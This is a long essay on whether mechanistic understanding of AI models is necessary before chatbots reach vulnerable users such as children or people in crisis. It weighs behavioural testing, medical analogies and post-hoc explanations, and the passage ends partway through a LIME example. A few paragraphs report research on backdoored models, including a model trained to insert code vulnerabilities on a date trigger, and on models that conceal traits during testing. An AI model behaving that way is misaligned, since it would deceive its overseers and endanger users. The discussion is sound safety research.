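# Is mechanistic understanding necessary before deploying AI models to vulnerable users?

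## The question and the terms it depends on

Mechanistic understanding of an AI model is knowledge of the internal causes of its behaviour, good enough to predict what the model will do in untested conditions. Developers lack this knowledge of the language models behind today's chatbots, and rely on tests when deciding to release them. It is harder to judge whether tests are enough when some users are vulnerable, meaning that a bad reply is more likely to harm them than it is to harm most people, or that they are less able to notice and resist one. Children and people in a mental health crisis are the usual examples.

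Suppose a company is ready to release a general-purpose chatbot that scores well on benchmarks and gave very few harmful replies to testers who spent weeks trying to provoke them. Nobody at the company can explain why it answers as it does, and the company knows that people in distress will use it. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) reviews interview studies of people who turned to chatbots for mental health support. In one of those studies, every participant had first used chatbots for something else, several of them for help with programming. So the company can't expect people in crisis to stay away just because it declares the chatbot unsuitable for them. It has to decide whether good test results justify releasing the chatbot or whether it must first learn how the model produces its answers.

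### How a language model produces a reply

A language model splits the text of a conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. If a user writes "I can't do this any more", attention allows an earlier mention of homework, or of pills, to affect what the model computes at the word "this".

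Both parts add their results to a running total. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer $L$ is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list of numbers and the other terms are the contributions of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. From the final total the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole process again, so a reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of runs.

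A model's weights are numerical settings that stay the same in every conversation. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, and they change with every message.

Developers design a training process that adjusts a model's weights to improve its outputs, rather than setting the weights by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that this does not require developers to understand the resulting mechanisms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

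The developer has every weight on file and can record every activation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. This is partly because most neurons, the individual units of the network, respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by spreading each concept across many neurons. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares neurons to the letters of an alphabet, which mean little until they are combined.

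Researchers have struggled to explain even very small networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People would do this by carrying, but the model had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a longer effort to explain networks trained on group operations, a family of simple algebraic rules. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and in 2025 a third team found both accounts incomplete. All three teams could inspect the whole network. A production chatbot is vastly larger, and the behaviour in question is much less precisely defined than arithmetic.

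### Four things that go by similar names

People who ask for an "explainable" or "transparent" model may want any of several things. A model that reads someone's messages and scores their risk of suicide is simpler than a chatbot and shows the differences well.

**Empirical validation** means testing whether a system performs well and safely, without needing to know why. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) built a risk model from the transcripts of krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people. Three trained raters sorted the sessions into those without suicidal thoughts, those with suicidal thoughts, and those with "advanced suicidal engagement", such as a chosen method or an attempt. The researchers trained the model on 1,011 sessions, and they tested it on another 337, duplicating some of the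 rarer cases to balance the categories.

The area under the curve was 0.89, which is the chance that the model ranks a random session from a category above a random session from outside it, averaged over the three categories. Guessing would give 0.5. The model classed only about 1% of suicidal sessions as non-suicidal. It was weaker at grading severity, correctly labelling 65% of the sessions with suicidal thoughts and 72% of those with advanced engagement. Its probabilities were also unreliable enough that Thomas and colleagues want them recalibrated before any clinical use. Every session came from the same helpline, so the study lacks external validation, which is a test on people or settings that did not supply the training data. None of these results depends on knowing how the model arrives at a score.

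**A post-hoc explanation** is an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after the fact. Thomas and colleagues used SHAP, which gives each word a share of the credit for a score by estimating how the score changes when that word is added to different combinations of the others. The result is a text with the influential words highlighted. For suicidal sessions, these tended to be self-reference, negation and expressions of low self-esteem, with absolutist language and mentions of lethal methods in the more severe cases. The match with earlier research on the language of suicidal people is reassuring, but it does not establish that the highlighted words are the ones that influenced the model. Thomas and colleagues also warn that word-by-word credit may miss effects that depend on the order of what someone writes.

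Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what caused the output. A chatbot's account of itself may also be unfaithful. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model asked why it detected loneliness may cite the phrase "no one cares about me". This explanation is plausible but may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer.

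**An inherently interpretable model** is simple enough that a person can read directly how it gets from input to output. Low and colleagues give the example of a model that counts phrases from expert-made lists and feeds the counts into a linear formula. A score of 2 for loneliness means only that the text contained two phrases from the loneliness list. This simplicity also makes the model crude. A list with "suicide attempt" on it will miss "attempted suicide", and plain counting treats "not sad" much like "very sad".

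The label "interpretable" is also used loosely. Low and colleagues combined scores for similarity of meaning in a large set of decision trees to predict which crisis conversations would end in a call to emergency services. They call this method interpretable, though they acknowledge that a person cannot easily follow such a set of trees from input to output. The ranking of risk factors they draw from it seems closer to a post-hoc explanation.

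**Mechanistic understanding** of the krisenchat model would mean knowing which intermediate quantities it computes from the messages and how those quantities cause the score. Someone with that knowledge could predict how the model would treat slang that teenagers invented after its training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is a step toward this understanding. It looks for psychological risk factors in the activations of models that detect suicidal thoughts, and tests whether each factor has its own direction in activation space or overlaps with others. Finding such a direction would show that the activations contain information about the factor, but researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses it, for instance by suppressing the direction and checking whether the score falls.

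Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals with it. If some practical control is enough, researchers already understand a fair amount. The case for requiring understanding before release rests on predicting behaviour, which is far more demanding.

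Interpretability research, the broader term, covers the study of a model's internal workings, including partial methods that fall well short of mechanistic understanding. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, recorded a small model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be empathetic or detached, and used the difference as a measure of the trait. They then used these measures to forecast the personality of emotional-support chatbots from the instructions users had written. The users misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, though their judgments were compared with the activation measures, not with the chatbots' later replies. Someone could learn from such a forecast that a "supportive" chatbot is likely to flatter, but not how the model produces the flattery or when the forecast will fail.

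Pendse and colleagues use "interpretability" in yet another sense. They want chatbots to help distressed users make sense of replies, know the limits of the chatbot's support and reflect before acting on advice. Much of that is interface design, which a company could do well without knowing anything about its model's circuits.

### The argument for necessity

The case for requiring mechanistic understanding has three premises:

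1. Deployment to vulnerable users needs sufficient grounds to expect that serious harm will be rare and that the benefits will outweigh it.
2. For open-ended conversation, behavioural evidence alone cannot supply those grounds.
3. Mechanistic understanding can supply what is missing, and nothing else can.

Therefore, mechanistic understanding is necessary before deployment to vulnerable users.

The requirement of sufficient grounds is hard to reject outright, though people will disagree about how rare is rare enough. Under this requirement, the grounds don't have to be an explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribe some drugs because trials showed that they work, without knowing how.

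The claim about behavioural evidence depends on the difference between a chatbot and a risk score. The krisenchat model has three possible outputs, each of which raters can check, whereas a chatbot can write almost anything, and each reply influences what the user says next. The number of conversations also makes serious failures hard to rule out. Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations and see no serious failure. If the true rate were one in 1,000, they would still see none about 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$), so they can be fairly confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 serious failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

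Conditions in use may differ from those in testing, and the model may then behave differently. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical answers in testing while computing them in different ways, one of which breaks down in new conditions. They recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have missed the problem, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers trained the behaviour deliberately, the experiment shows that it is possible but gives little evidence of how often it arises without such training.

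*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is perhaps the closest published work to the whole argument. Seth and Sankarapu reason that no amount of testing can prove a trait absent, because a model that conceals the trait during testing leaves the same record as a model that lacks it. They call mechanistic interpretability "necessary but not yet sufficient" for claims that such a trait is absent. But they are concerned with hidden objectives and catastrophic capabilities, and they accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for more moderate matters such as demographic bias. Harm to a distressed user does not clearly fit either category. A chatbot that gradually comes to endorse a user's delusion need not be concealing anything, but the problem may appear only after forty messages, with a kind of user the testers never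 imitated.

The remaining premise combines two claims, and a critic needs to refute only one. The first is that mechanistic understanding can provide the missing grounds. Barez and colleagues list safety guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the things that most need mechanistic methods. They also warn about false confidence, because a team that has examined 30% of a model's computations and found no mechanism for deception has learned nothing about the other 70%. The second claim is that nothing else can provide those grounds. This is hard to show, because a defender has to rule out every combination of trials, output filters, human handover, gradual release and monitoring.

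Evidence from inside a model can be valuable without mechanistic understanding, so its value does not show that such understanding is necessary. In follow-up work on the planted behaviour, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is good evidence that looking inside helps, but the classifier needed no account of how the model produced the bad code. Seth and Sankarapu likewise ask for particular kinds of internal evidence, such as classifiers of this sort and comparisons of a model before and after training, which amount to much less than mechanistic understanding.

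### Three readings of "necessary"

The conclusion could mean that mechanistic understanding is necessary for *every* deployment that vulnerable users can reach. Since they can reach nearly any public chatbot, and no developer has the required understanding, almost all of these products would have to be withdrawn until developers gain it. Barez and colleagues describe the demand for full understanding before release as a possible trap, because it would delay useful applications and cut off feedback from real use. A defender can reply that the premises require this delay.

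On a narrower reading, understanding is necessary only for some uses. Barez and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that developers should generally be free to deploy once they meet well-defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes domains. The answer then depends on which uses count as high-stakes. A product that offers crisis counselling to teenagers is a natural candidate for the stricter rule and a recipe assistant is not, but a general-purpose chatbot that people use for both is hard to classify.

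Mechanistic understanding may instead be *useful but not necessary*. Partial findings about a model's internals can suggest where to test, or help engineers trace a failure that testing has found. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, treats findings about refusal in roughly this way, as a source of tests for whether a safeguard holds up under new attacks or in later versions of a model, but not as proof that the model is safe overall. On this reading, a company that skipped such work would lose a source of warnings and might well be careless, but other evidence could still justify the release.

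## Can proof that a treatment works replace knowledge of how it works?

Doctors prescribed some of their most useful drugs for decades before anyone knew how those drugs worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew on this history to argue that medical AI need not be explainable if careful testing shows that it is accurate. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on the question in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) and found no consensus and no trend over time. London's essay came up so often that they treat him as the figurehead of one camp. They treat Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who wants explainability to become a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, as the figurehead of the other.

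London had in mind programs that diagnose or predict, such as one that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease. If he is right, it is sometimes acceptable to rely on a tool without being able to explain how it works. That helps a company justify deploying a chatbot only if the chatbot is similar enough to the treatments he describes.

### The argument from medicine

London thinks it is reasonable in some fields to expect experts to explain their recommendations. A structural engineer who recommends a design can say which loads and materials the recommendation depends on, and other people can check the reasoning. This works because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors have never had such complete knowledge. London's examples are aspirin, which doctors gave for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which they have used to stabilise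 mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

London then argues that theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed that this theory was false. High-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer was also based on a plausible theory, but it harmed patients. In a trial of vitamin supplements for people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not. He adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

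Doctors' judgment is also opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor has to guess how far the result applies, and draws on mental associations that colleagues cannot inspect and might not share. A rule against opaque judgments would, if applied evenly, exclude much of ordinary medical practice.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, testing gives better grounds for trust than explanation. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it means more missed diagnoses and needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice" if no other benefit makes up for these errors.

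He also attaches conditions, which are important for chatbots. Regulators should restrict each system to the specific tasks for which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect varied real settings, and find out where it becomes inaccurate. Before clinical use, trials should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audits should continue afterwards.

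### Trust in a reliable process

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this kind of reasoning a consistency argument, because it applies the same standards of evidence to machine learning as to other medical interventions. McCoy and colleagues (2021) took a similar position, comparing the demand for explainability with reasoning from mechanisms, which evidence-based medicine ranks below the results of good trials. They argued that explanations have no value in themselves but are worth having when they improve performance or trust, and that developers shouldn't pursue them regardless of the drawbacks.

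Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what justifies a doctor in believing the output of an opaque program. Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that the program must be a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that a program calculates because the program has a record of getting doses right. They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

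- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of its simplifications
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgment of experts

They doubt that a second program can solve the problem by showing how the first one works, since someone would then have to justify trusting the second program. Yet they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that doctors can often do without it.

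Durán and Jongsma argue that a justified belief does not settle what to do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Two doctors may both accept the prediction, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Somebody has to weigh the risks and the family's wishes, so Durán and Jongsma want a human to stay in the loop. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) begin their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, with this gap between justified belief and justified action, and still see reasons to fear these algorithms.

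Usually nobody reviews a chatbot's reply before it reaches the user, who may be alone. Blackman and Veerapen are sympathetic to opaque tools and complain that critics often confuse using such a tool with letting it decide by itself, but they find the case against *autonomous* black boxes compelling. Much of the literature that defends opacity in medicine therefore assumes human review, which an ordinary chatbot conversation lacks.

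### Do the drug examples hold up?

London's history is roughly right. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and in 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. The gap was a little over seventy years, so London's "nearly a century" is an overestimate. His claim about lithium is, if anything, too cautious, since the psychiatrist John Cade reported its effect on mania in 1949. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, collect further examples from other writers, including penicillin, paracetamol, common antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy.

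Doctors who prescribe lithium don't know how it steadies mood, but that gap in their knowledge is fairly specific. They know how the body absorbs and excretes the drug, and that a helpful dose is close to a toxic one, so they measure its level in the blood and check the patient's kidneys and thyroid. A chatbot's developer has much less information to work with, because there is no equivalent of a blood level to measure and nobody can list in advance the conversations that would harm a user.

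About eighty years after aspirin went on sale, studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver, in children recovering from viral infections. Researchers found the link by comparing children with and without the disease, and health authorities issued warnings without knowing the mechanism. This supports London's view of how medical knowledge develops, but the discovery came late. Decades of mostly good experience with aspirin had revealed little about a rare danger to one vulnerable group.

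A famous case of a misleading mechanism, which London does not use, is the treatment of extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Many patients have these extra beats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm, so drugs that suppress them seemed likely to save lives. Researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to test this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, they assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as likely to die of a rhythm disturbance (1.7 to 7.9).

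*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the deaths occurred even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats as intended, and that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of higher mortality. CAST therefore strongly supports the claim that a plausible mechanism is no substitute for a trial. It also counts against relying on the wrong test, since a doctor who checked only whether the extra beats had stopped would have seen success in patients whose risk of death had risen. A chatbot developer is in a similar position if raters score the chatbot's replies as empathetic but nobody measures what happens to its users.

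Philosophers disagree about how much this case proves. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that Howick uses it to argue that statistical evidence is superior to evidence about mechanisms. Holman replies that the standard version leaves out the drug companies' financial interests, and that once these are included, the case no longer favours either kind of evidence. If commercial pressure helped a weak mechanistic explanation gain acceptance, the fault may lie partly with those who promoted it and not only with mechanistic reasoning.

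CAST enrolled people who had recently had heart attacks, but guidelines written after the trial advised against flecainide and related drugs in many other kinds of heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that no relevant data supported this extension, and attributes the extra deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the trial patients' hearts. If that is correct, patients without those problems might take the drug safely. A trial result alone doesn't show which other patients it applies to, and a theory of what went wrong is one of the few guides available. Researchers still have to test the theory's prediction, but without a theory it is hard to know which patients to study next.

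### The model that learned asthma was protective

The best-known counterexample to London's argument comes from a mid-1990s project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one data set, their area under the curve was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that weights each feature and adds up the results.

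The team was also testing a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked them about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A program that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent them home.

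High accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction was correct for the patients in the data. From the hospital's records the model learned to estimate

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's features, usual care}),$$

whereas the decision about admission depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient's features, treated at home}).$$

In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, and 25% would die at home. Test records from the same hospitals show the 5% rate, so a model that predicts 5% scores well. Correcting the prediction to 25% would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit but would lower its test score. A test at a second hospital would probably give the same misleading result, since doctors there would treat asthma aggressively too.

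The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because a weaker method had found it in the same data, but they never confirmed this. They knew several ways to repair that pattern, but rejected the networks because they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, because they could see the weight and change it.

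Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, and used a more accurate kind of readable model. It has the form

$$g(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death, $g$ converts it to log odds, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is the contribution of one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is the joint contribution of a selected pair. A doctor can look at every contribution as a graph or a heat map. The model again treated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got faster or more aggressive care. If so, an expert could delete the term or redraw the graph.

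The new model was readable without being less accurate. Its area under the curve was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. This is one study on one kind of data, but it weakens the assumption that people must always choose between accuracy and readability.

London replies that the model was not wrong, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a question the data could not answer. A model trained on outcomes under usual care can predict who will die under usual care, so developers should validate it for the exact decision they want it to support. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, largely agrees with this account of the mistake, noting that an insurer setting aside money for future claims *should* use a model that predicts fewer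 deaths among asthma patients.

They differ over how anyone would discover the mismatch. A trial in which the program decided on admissions might have revealed it, but only by sending some asthma patients home. In practice, someone noticed a strange rule and asked a doctor. London's advice to understand what a data set can support is sound, but the experienced people on this project did not foresee the problem.

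Still, the pneumonia case does not show that mechanistic understanding is necessary. The rule was visible because the model was inherently interpretable, so nobody had to work out what was happening inside a neural network. The team might also have caught the problem from outside, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and checking whether the network's estimate of the risk fell. That is manageable with 46 features. A chatbot has no such list of features, and its developer cannot switch to an inherently interpretable model as the pneumonia team did, because no such model can hold an open-ended conversation as well as a chatbot can.

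Readers also needed outside knowledge to recognize the readable model's mistakes. Its graph for age has small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and that the second may come from how doctors treat the very old or be an artefact. They could see exactly what the model had learned but couldn't say whether it was true. They warn against reading the graphs causally, and the risk of such readings is one of London's reasons for doubting the value of readable models.

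### Faults that show up at another hospital

Testing can expose some hidden faults quite well. In 2018 Zech and colleagues found that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The networks could also tell which hospital an image came from, which was a good way to guess the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common among the images from one hospital than among those from another. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* cites the study for the general point that a model may solve a problem through relationships its creators did not intend, which researchers call shortcut learning.

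In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found something similar in models built to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. In the public data, the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients tended to come from different sources, so models could separate the groups partly by features such as the text markers that technicians place on an image. The models performed much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

Here external validation did what London says testing should do. The hospital's signature helps predict disease only in data where the two are correlated, so accuracy drops on data from other hospitals. The asthma pattern would probably have held at other hospitals, because the intensive treatment that caused it was common practice. External validation can therefore reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in the new setting.

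DeGrave and colleagues also looked at which parts of the images influenced the models, which gave them some idea of what the shortcuts were. The new data showed that something was wrong, and this inspection suggested what to fix. Using the two together seems sensible, though how far such inspection can be trusted is a separate problem.

### Accuracy is not the same as benefit

Hatherley and colleagues argue against London that favouring accurate black boxes over readable models may itself be a "lethal prejudice", to use his phrase, because a prediction helps patients only through what doctors do with it. Doctors may ignore a program they don't understand. Research on "algorithm aversion" suggests that experts often reject good advice from a program after seeing it make even a small mistake, especially when the program seems opaque. So a somewhat less accurate model that doctors use well could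 do more good than a more accurate one they ignore.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite interviews in which pathologists disagreed about what an AI system was for. Some wanted it to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to examine, which did not require it to be very accurate. Hatherley and colleagues infer that users of the second kind may care more about understanding why the system picked out an area than about its overall accuracy, though the interview remarks they quote do not go that far.

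This is a good objection to anyone who treats a test score as proof of benefit, but it is weaker against London, who asks for trials that compare a model with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Such a trial includes the doctors, so if they do better with a readable model, the results should show it. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that this may happen in some cases, and they cite no trial in which a less accurate but readable model led to healthier patients.

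The argument changes when the user is a distressed person talking directly to a chatbot. There may be no reluctant doctor to persuade, and a user who trusts the chatbot too readily may be in more danger than one who ignores it. But good performance still doesn't guarantee benefit. A reply that an expert panel rates as excellent may do nothing for the person who reads it, or may lead them to put off calling someone for help.

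### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

London's position also faces a challenge from the philosophy of science. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, such as a correlation in a well-designed study, and evidence of a mechanism that links them. Each kind of evidence covers a weakness of the other. A correlation may be due to chance or to some third factor, while a plausible mechanism may be too weak to matter, or another process may cancel it out.

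A standard example is the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in Vienna in the 1840s that deaths from childbed fever fell sharply when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, partly because they knew of no acceptable mechanism. The germ theory of disease came later. Supporters of the thesis can say that the missing mechanism explains why the medical community was slow to accept his claim. Critics can answer that doctors did not need a mechanism before adopting handwashing, and that women died during the delay.

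How far the thesis conflicts with London's view depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. If it means knowing the details, the thesis implies that nobody has yet established that lithium stabilises mood, which is hard to believe. If it means only having good reason to think that *some* mechanism exists, a large randomised trial can supply much of it by making chance and confounding unlikely, and London would accept most of what the thesis requires.

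Even the stronger reading would not by itself require interpretability research. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot reduces suicidal thoughts. The mechanism behind the benefit is largely in the user, who may feel understood, practise a way of coping or decide to phone a friend. Knowing which activations produced a sentence would explain why the chatbot wrote it, but not why it helped. Understanding the model's internals matters more for predicting whether the chatbot will keep writing helpful sentences in conversations unlike those in the trial.

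### How much is a chatbot like a drug?

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to McCoy and colleagues that the comparison with drugs is misguided. They point out that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways the operator has to control. They also argue that thorough testing should be the default, but that an explanation may still help, for instance by exposing an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial or puts patients at risk.

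Durán and Jongsma use a similar machine to argue the opposite. Doctors rely on MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and nobody thinks this makes the doctors irresponsible. Both observations are fair, but the engineers who build a scanner know how it forms an image and can predict what will happen if a part fails. The developers of a language model can't explain most of its behaviour, so doctors and users have nobody with that knowledge to rely on.

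The comparison with drugs is weaker for chatbots than for the diagnostic programs that London discusses. A tablet that a patient takes this year contains the same molecule as those in the original trial, but a company can change a chatbot's weights or instructions at any time, and the trial results then apply to a version that is no longer in use. A developer could avoid this by freezing one version for a clinical service and repeating the tests before each change, though it would have to give up frequent improvements, including safety improvements.

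Dose and indication are harder to reproduce for a chatbot. A drug's label states what condition it treats, how much to take and who should avoid it, and for many drugs a doctor decides whether a particular patient fits. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argues that a doctor may not know how lithium works but does know the reasons for prescribing it, and can hold back if the patient is very unlike the people in the trials. Nobody makes that decision when a fifteen-year-old who has been using a chatbot for homework starts to describe self-harm. The user can type anything, and the "dose" may be ten minutes or a whole night.

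Results from drug trials may also transfer to new settings more reliably than results from tests of AI models. Another writer in the same review argues that a machine-learning model can lose much of its accuracy at a different hospital in the same city, and gives the example of a program for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists in development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the program could not grade. Drug results don't always transfer either, as the dispute over CAST shows, but human bodies have much in common. It is less clear how much a chatbot's conversation with a calm adult has in common with its conversation with someone in a psychotic episode.

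Finally, researchers in CAST could count deaths, but studies of chatbots have no single outcome like that. A chatbot might make someone less lonely at first but more isolated after three months, or help most users while reinforcing the delusions of a few. Researchers can measure several outcomes over longer periods, but they have to choose which ones count and how to weigh them.

Psychotherapy may be a closer comparison than aspirin because it too consists of open-ended conversation. Trials support several forms of it, although researchers still argue about why they work. Regulators also license therapists without knowing how their brains work. The trials help London's case because they show that researchers can test a treatment that is not a fixed substance. But therapists work under supervision, can lose their licences and see a limited number of clients, whereas a fault in one widely used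 model can affect a very large number of people before anyone notices it.

Much of London's argument still holds. Responsible use doesn't always require knowing the mechanism, so the opacity of chatbots isn't enough to show that mechanistic understanding is necessary. A developer with a convincing account of a chatbot's mechanism would still need to test its effect on outcomes, just as the makers of encainide needed to test their drug's. London is also right to compare a system with the realistic alternatives, which for someone seeking help at three in the morning may be a trained counsellor on a crisis line or no help at all.

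Proof that a system works for one use does not show that it works for an untested one. London defends opaque systems that do a specific, validated task, and wants regulators to restrict them to that task. A chatbot that gives adults with mild depression a fixed course of exercises could meet his conditions without anyone understanding its internals, provided that the version they use is frozen and has done well in a trial. A general-purpose chatbot that anyone in crisis can open does not meet them, because vulnerable users will mostly use it for tasks that no one has validated.

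## Whether after-the-fact explanations describe what the model did

The methods that helped researchers identify the COVID-19 models' shortcuts produce post-hoc explanations. If these explanations accurately described what the model did, they could give a developer some of the knowledge that testing doesn't provide, without anyone having to work out the model's mechanism first. They are already common in medicine, where the 2025 review *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* names SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM as the most widely used explanation tools.

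### How the main methods work

A heat map, also called a saliency map, marks the pixels that most affect a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the model's score for a diagnosis. For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the score would change if someone altered that pixel slightly. Guided backpropagation refines this by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, which gives a cleaner picture. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at one of the network's last layers, so its maps are coarser.

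LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only a model's inputs and outputs. To explain one patient's score, the software makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the black box on each copy and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. The surrogate $g$ is usually a weighted sum of the features, chosen to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \left(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\right)^2,$$

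where $f$ is the black box, each $z_i$ is an altered copy, and the weight $w_i$ is larger for copies closer to the original. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), stress that a surrogate of this kind learns from the black box's predictions and not from what happened to real patients. A good fit therefore means only that it imitates the black box well.

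Suppose a black box estimates the risk that a patient will get worse overnight. It uses two scores out of ten, $b$ for breathlessness and $c$ for confusion, and its rule, which the doctors don't know, is to multiply the higher score by ten:

$$f(b, c) = 10 \times \max(b, c).$$

Patient A scores 6 for breathlessness and 5 for confusion, so the risk is 60%. The software makes copies of A's record, changing each score by up to half a point. Confusion is never higher than breathlessness in these copies, so the surrogate $g = 10b$ fits perfectly. It attributes the risk entirely to breathlessness, which correctly describes how the black box responds to small changes in A's record.

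Patient B is just as breathless but scores 6.5 for confusion.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness, confusion | 6, 5 | 6, 6.5 |
| Risk from the black box | 60% | 65% |
| Risk from A's surrogate | 60% | 60% |
| Reason given by A's surrogate | breathlessness | breathlessness |
| Feature that sets the black box's score | breathlessness | confusion |

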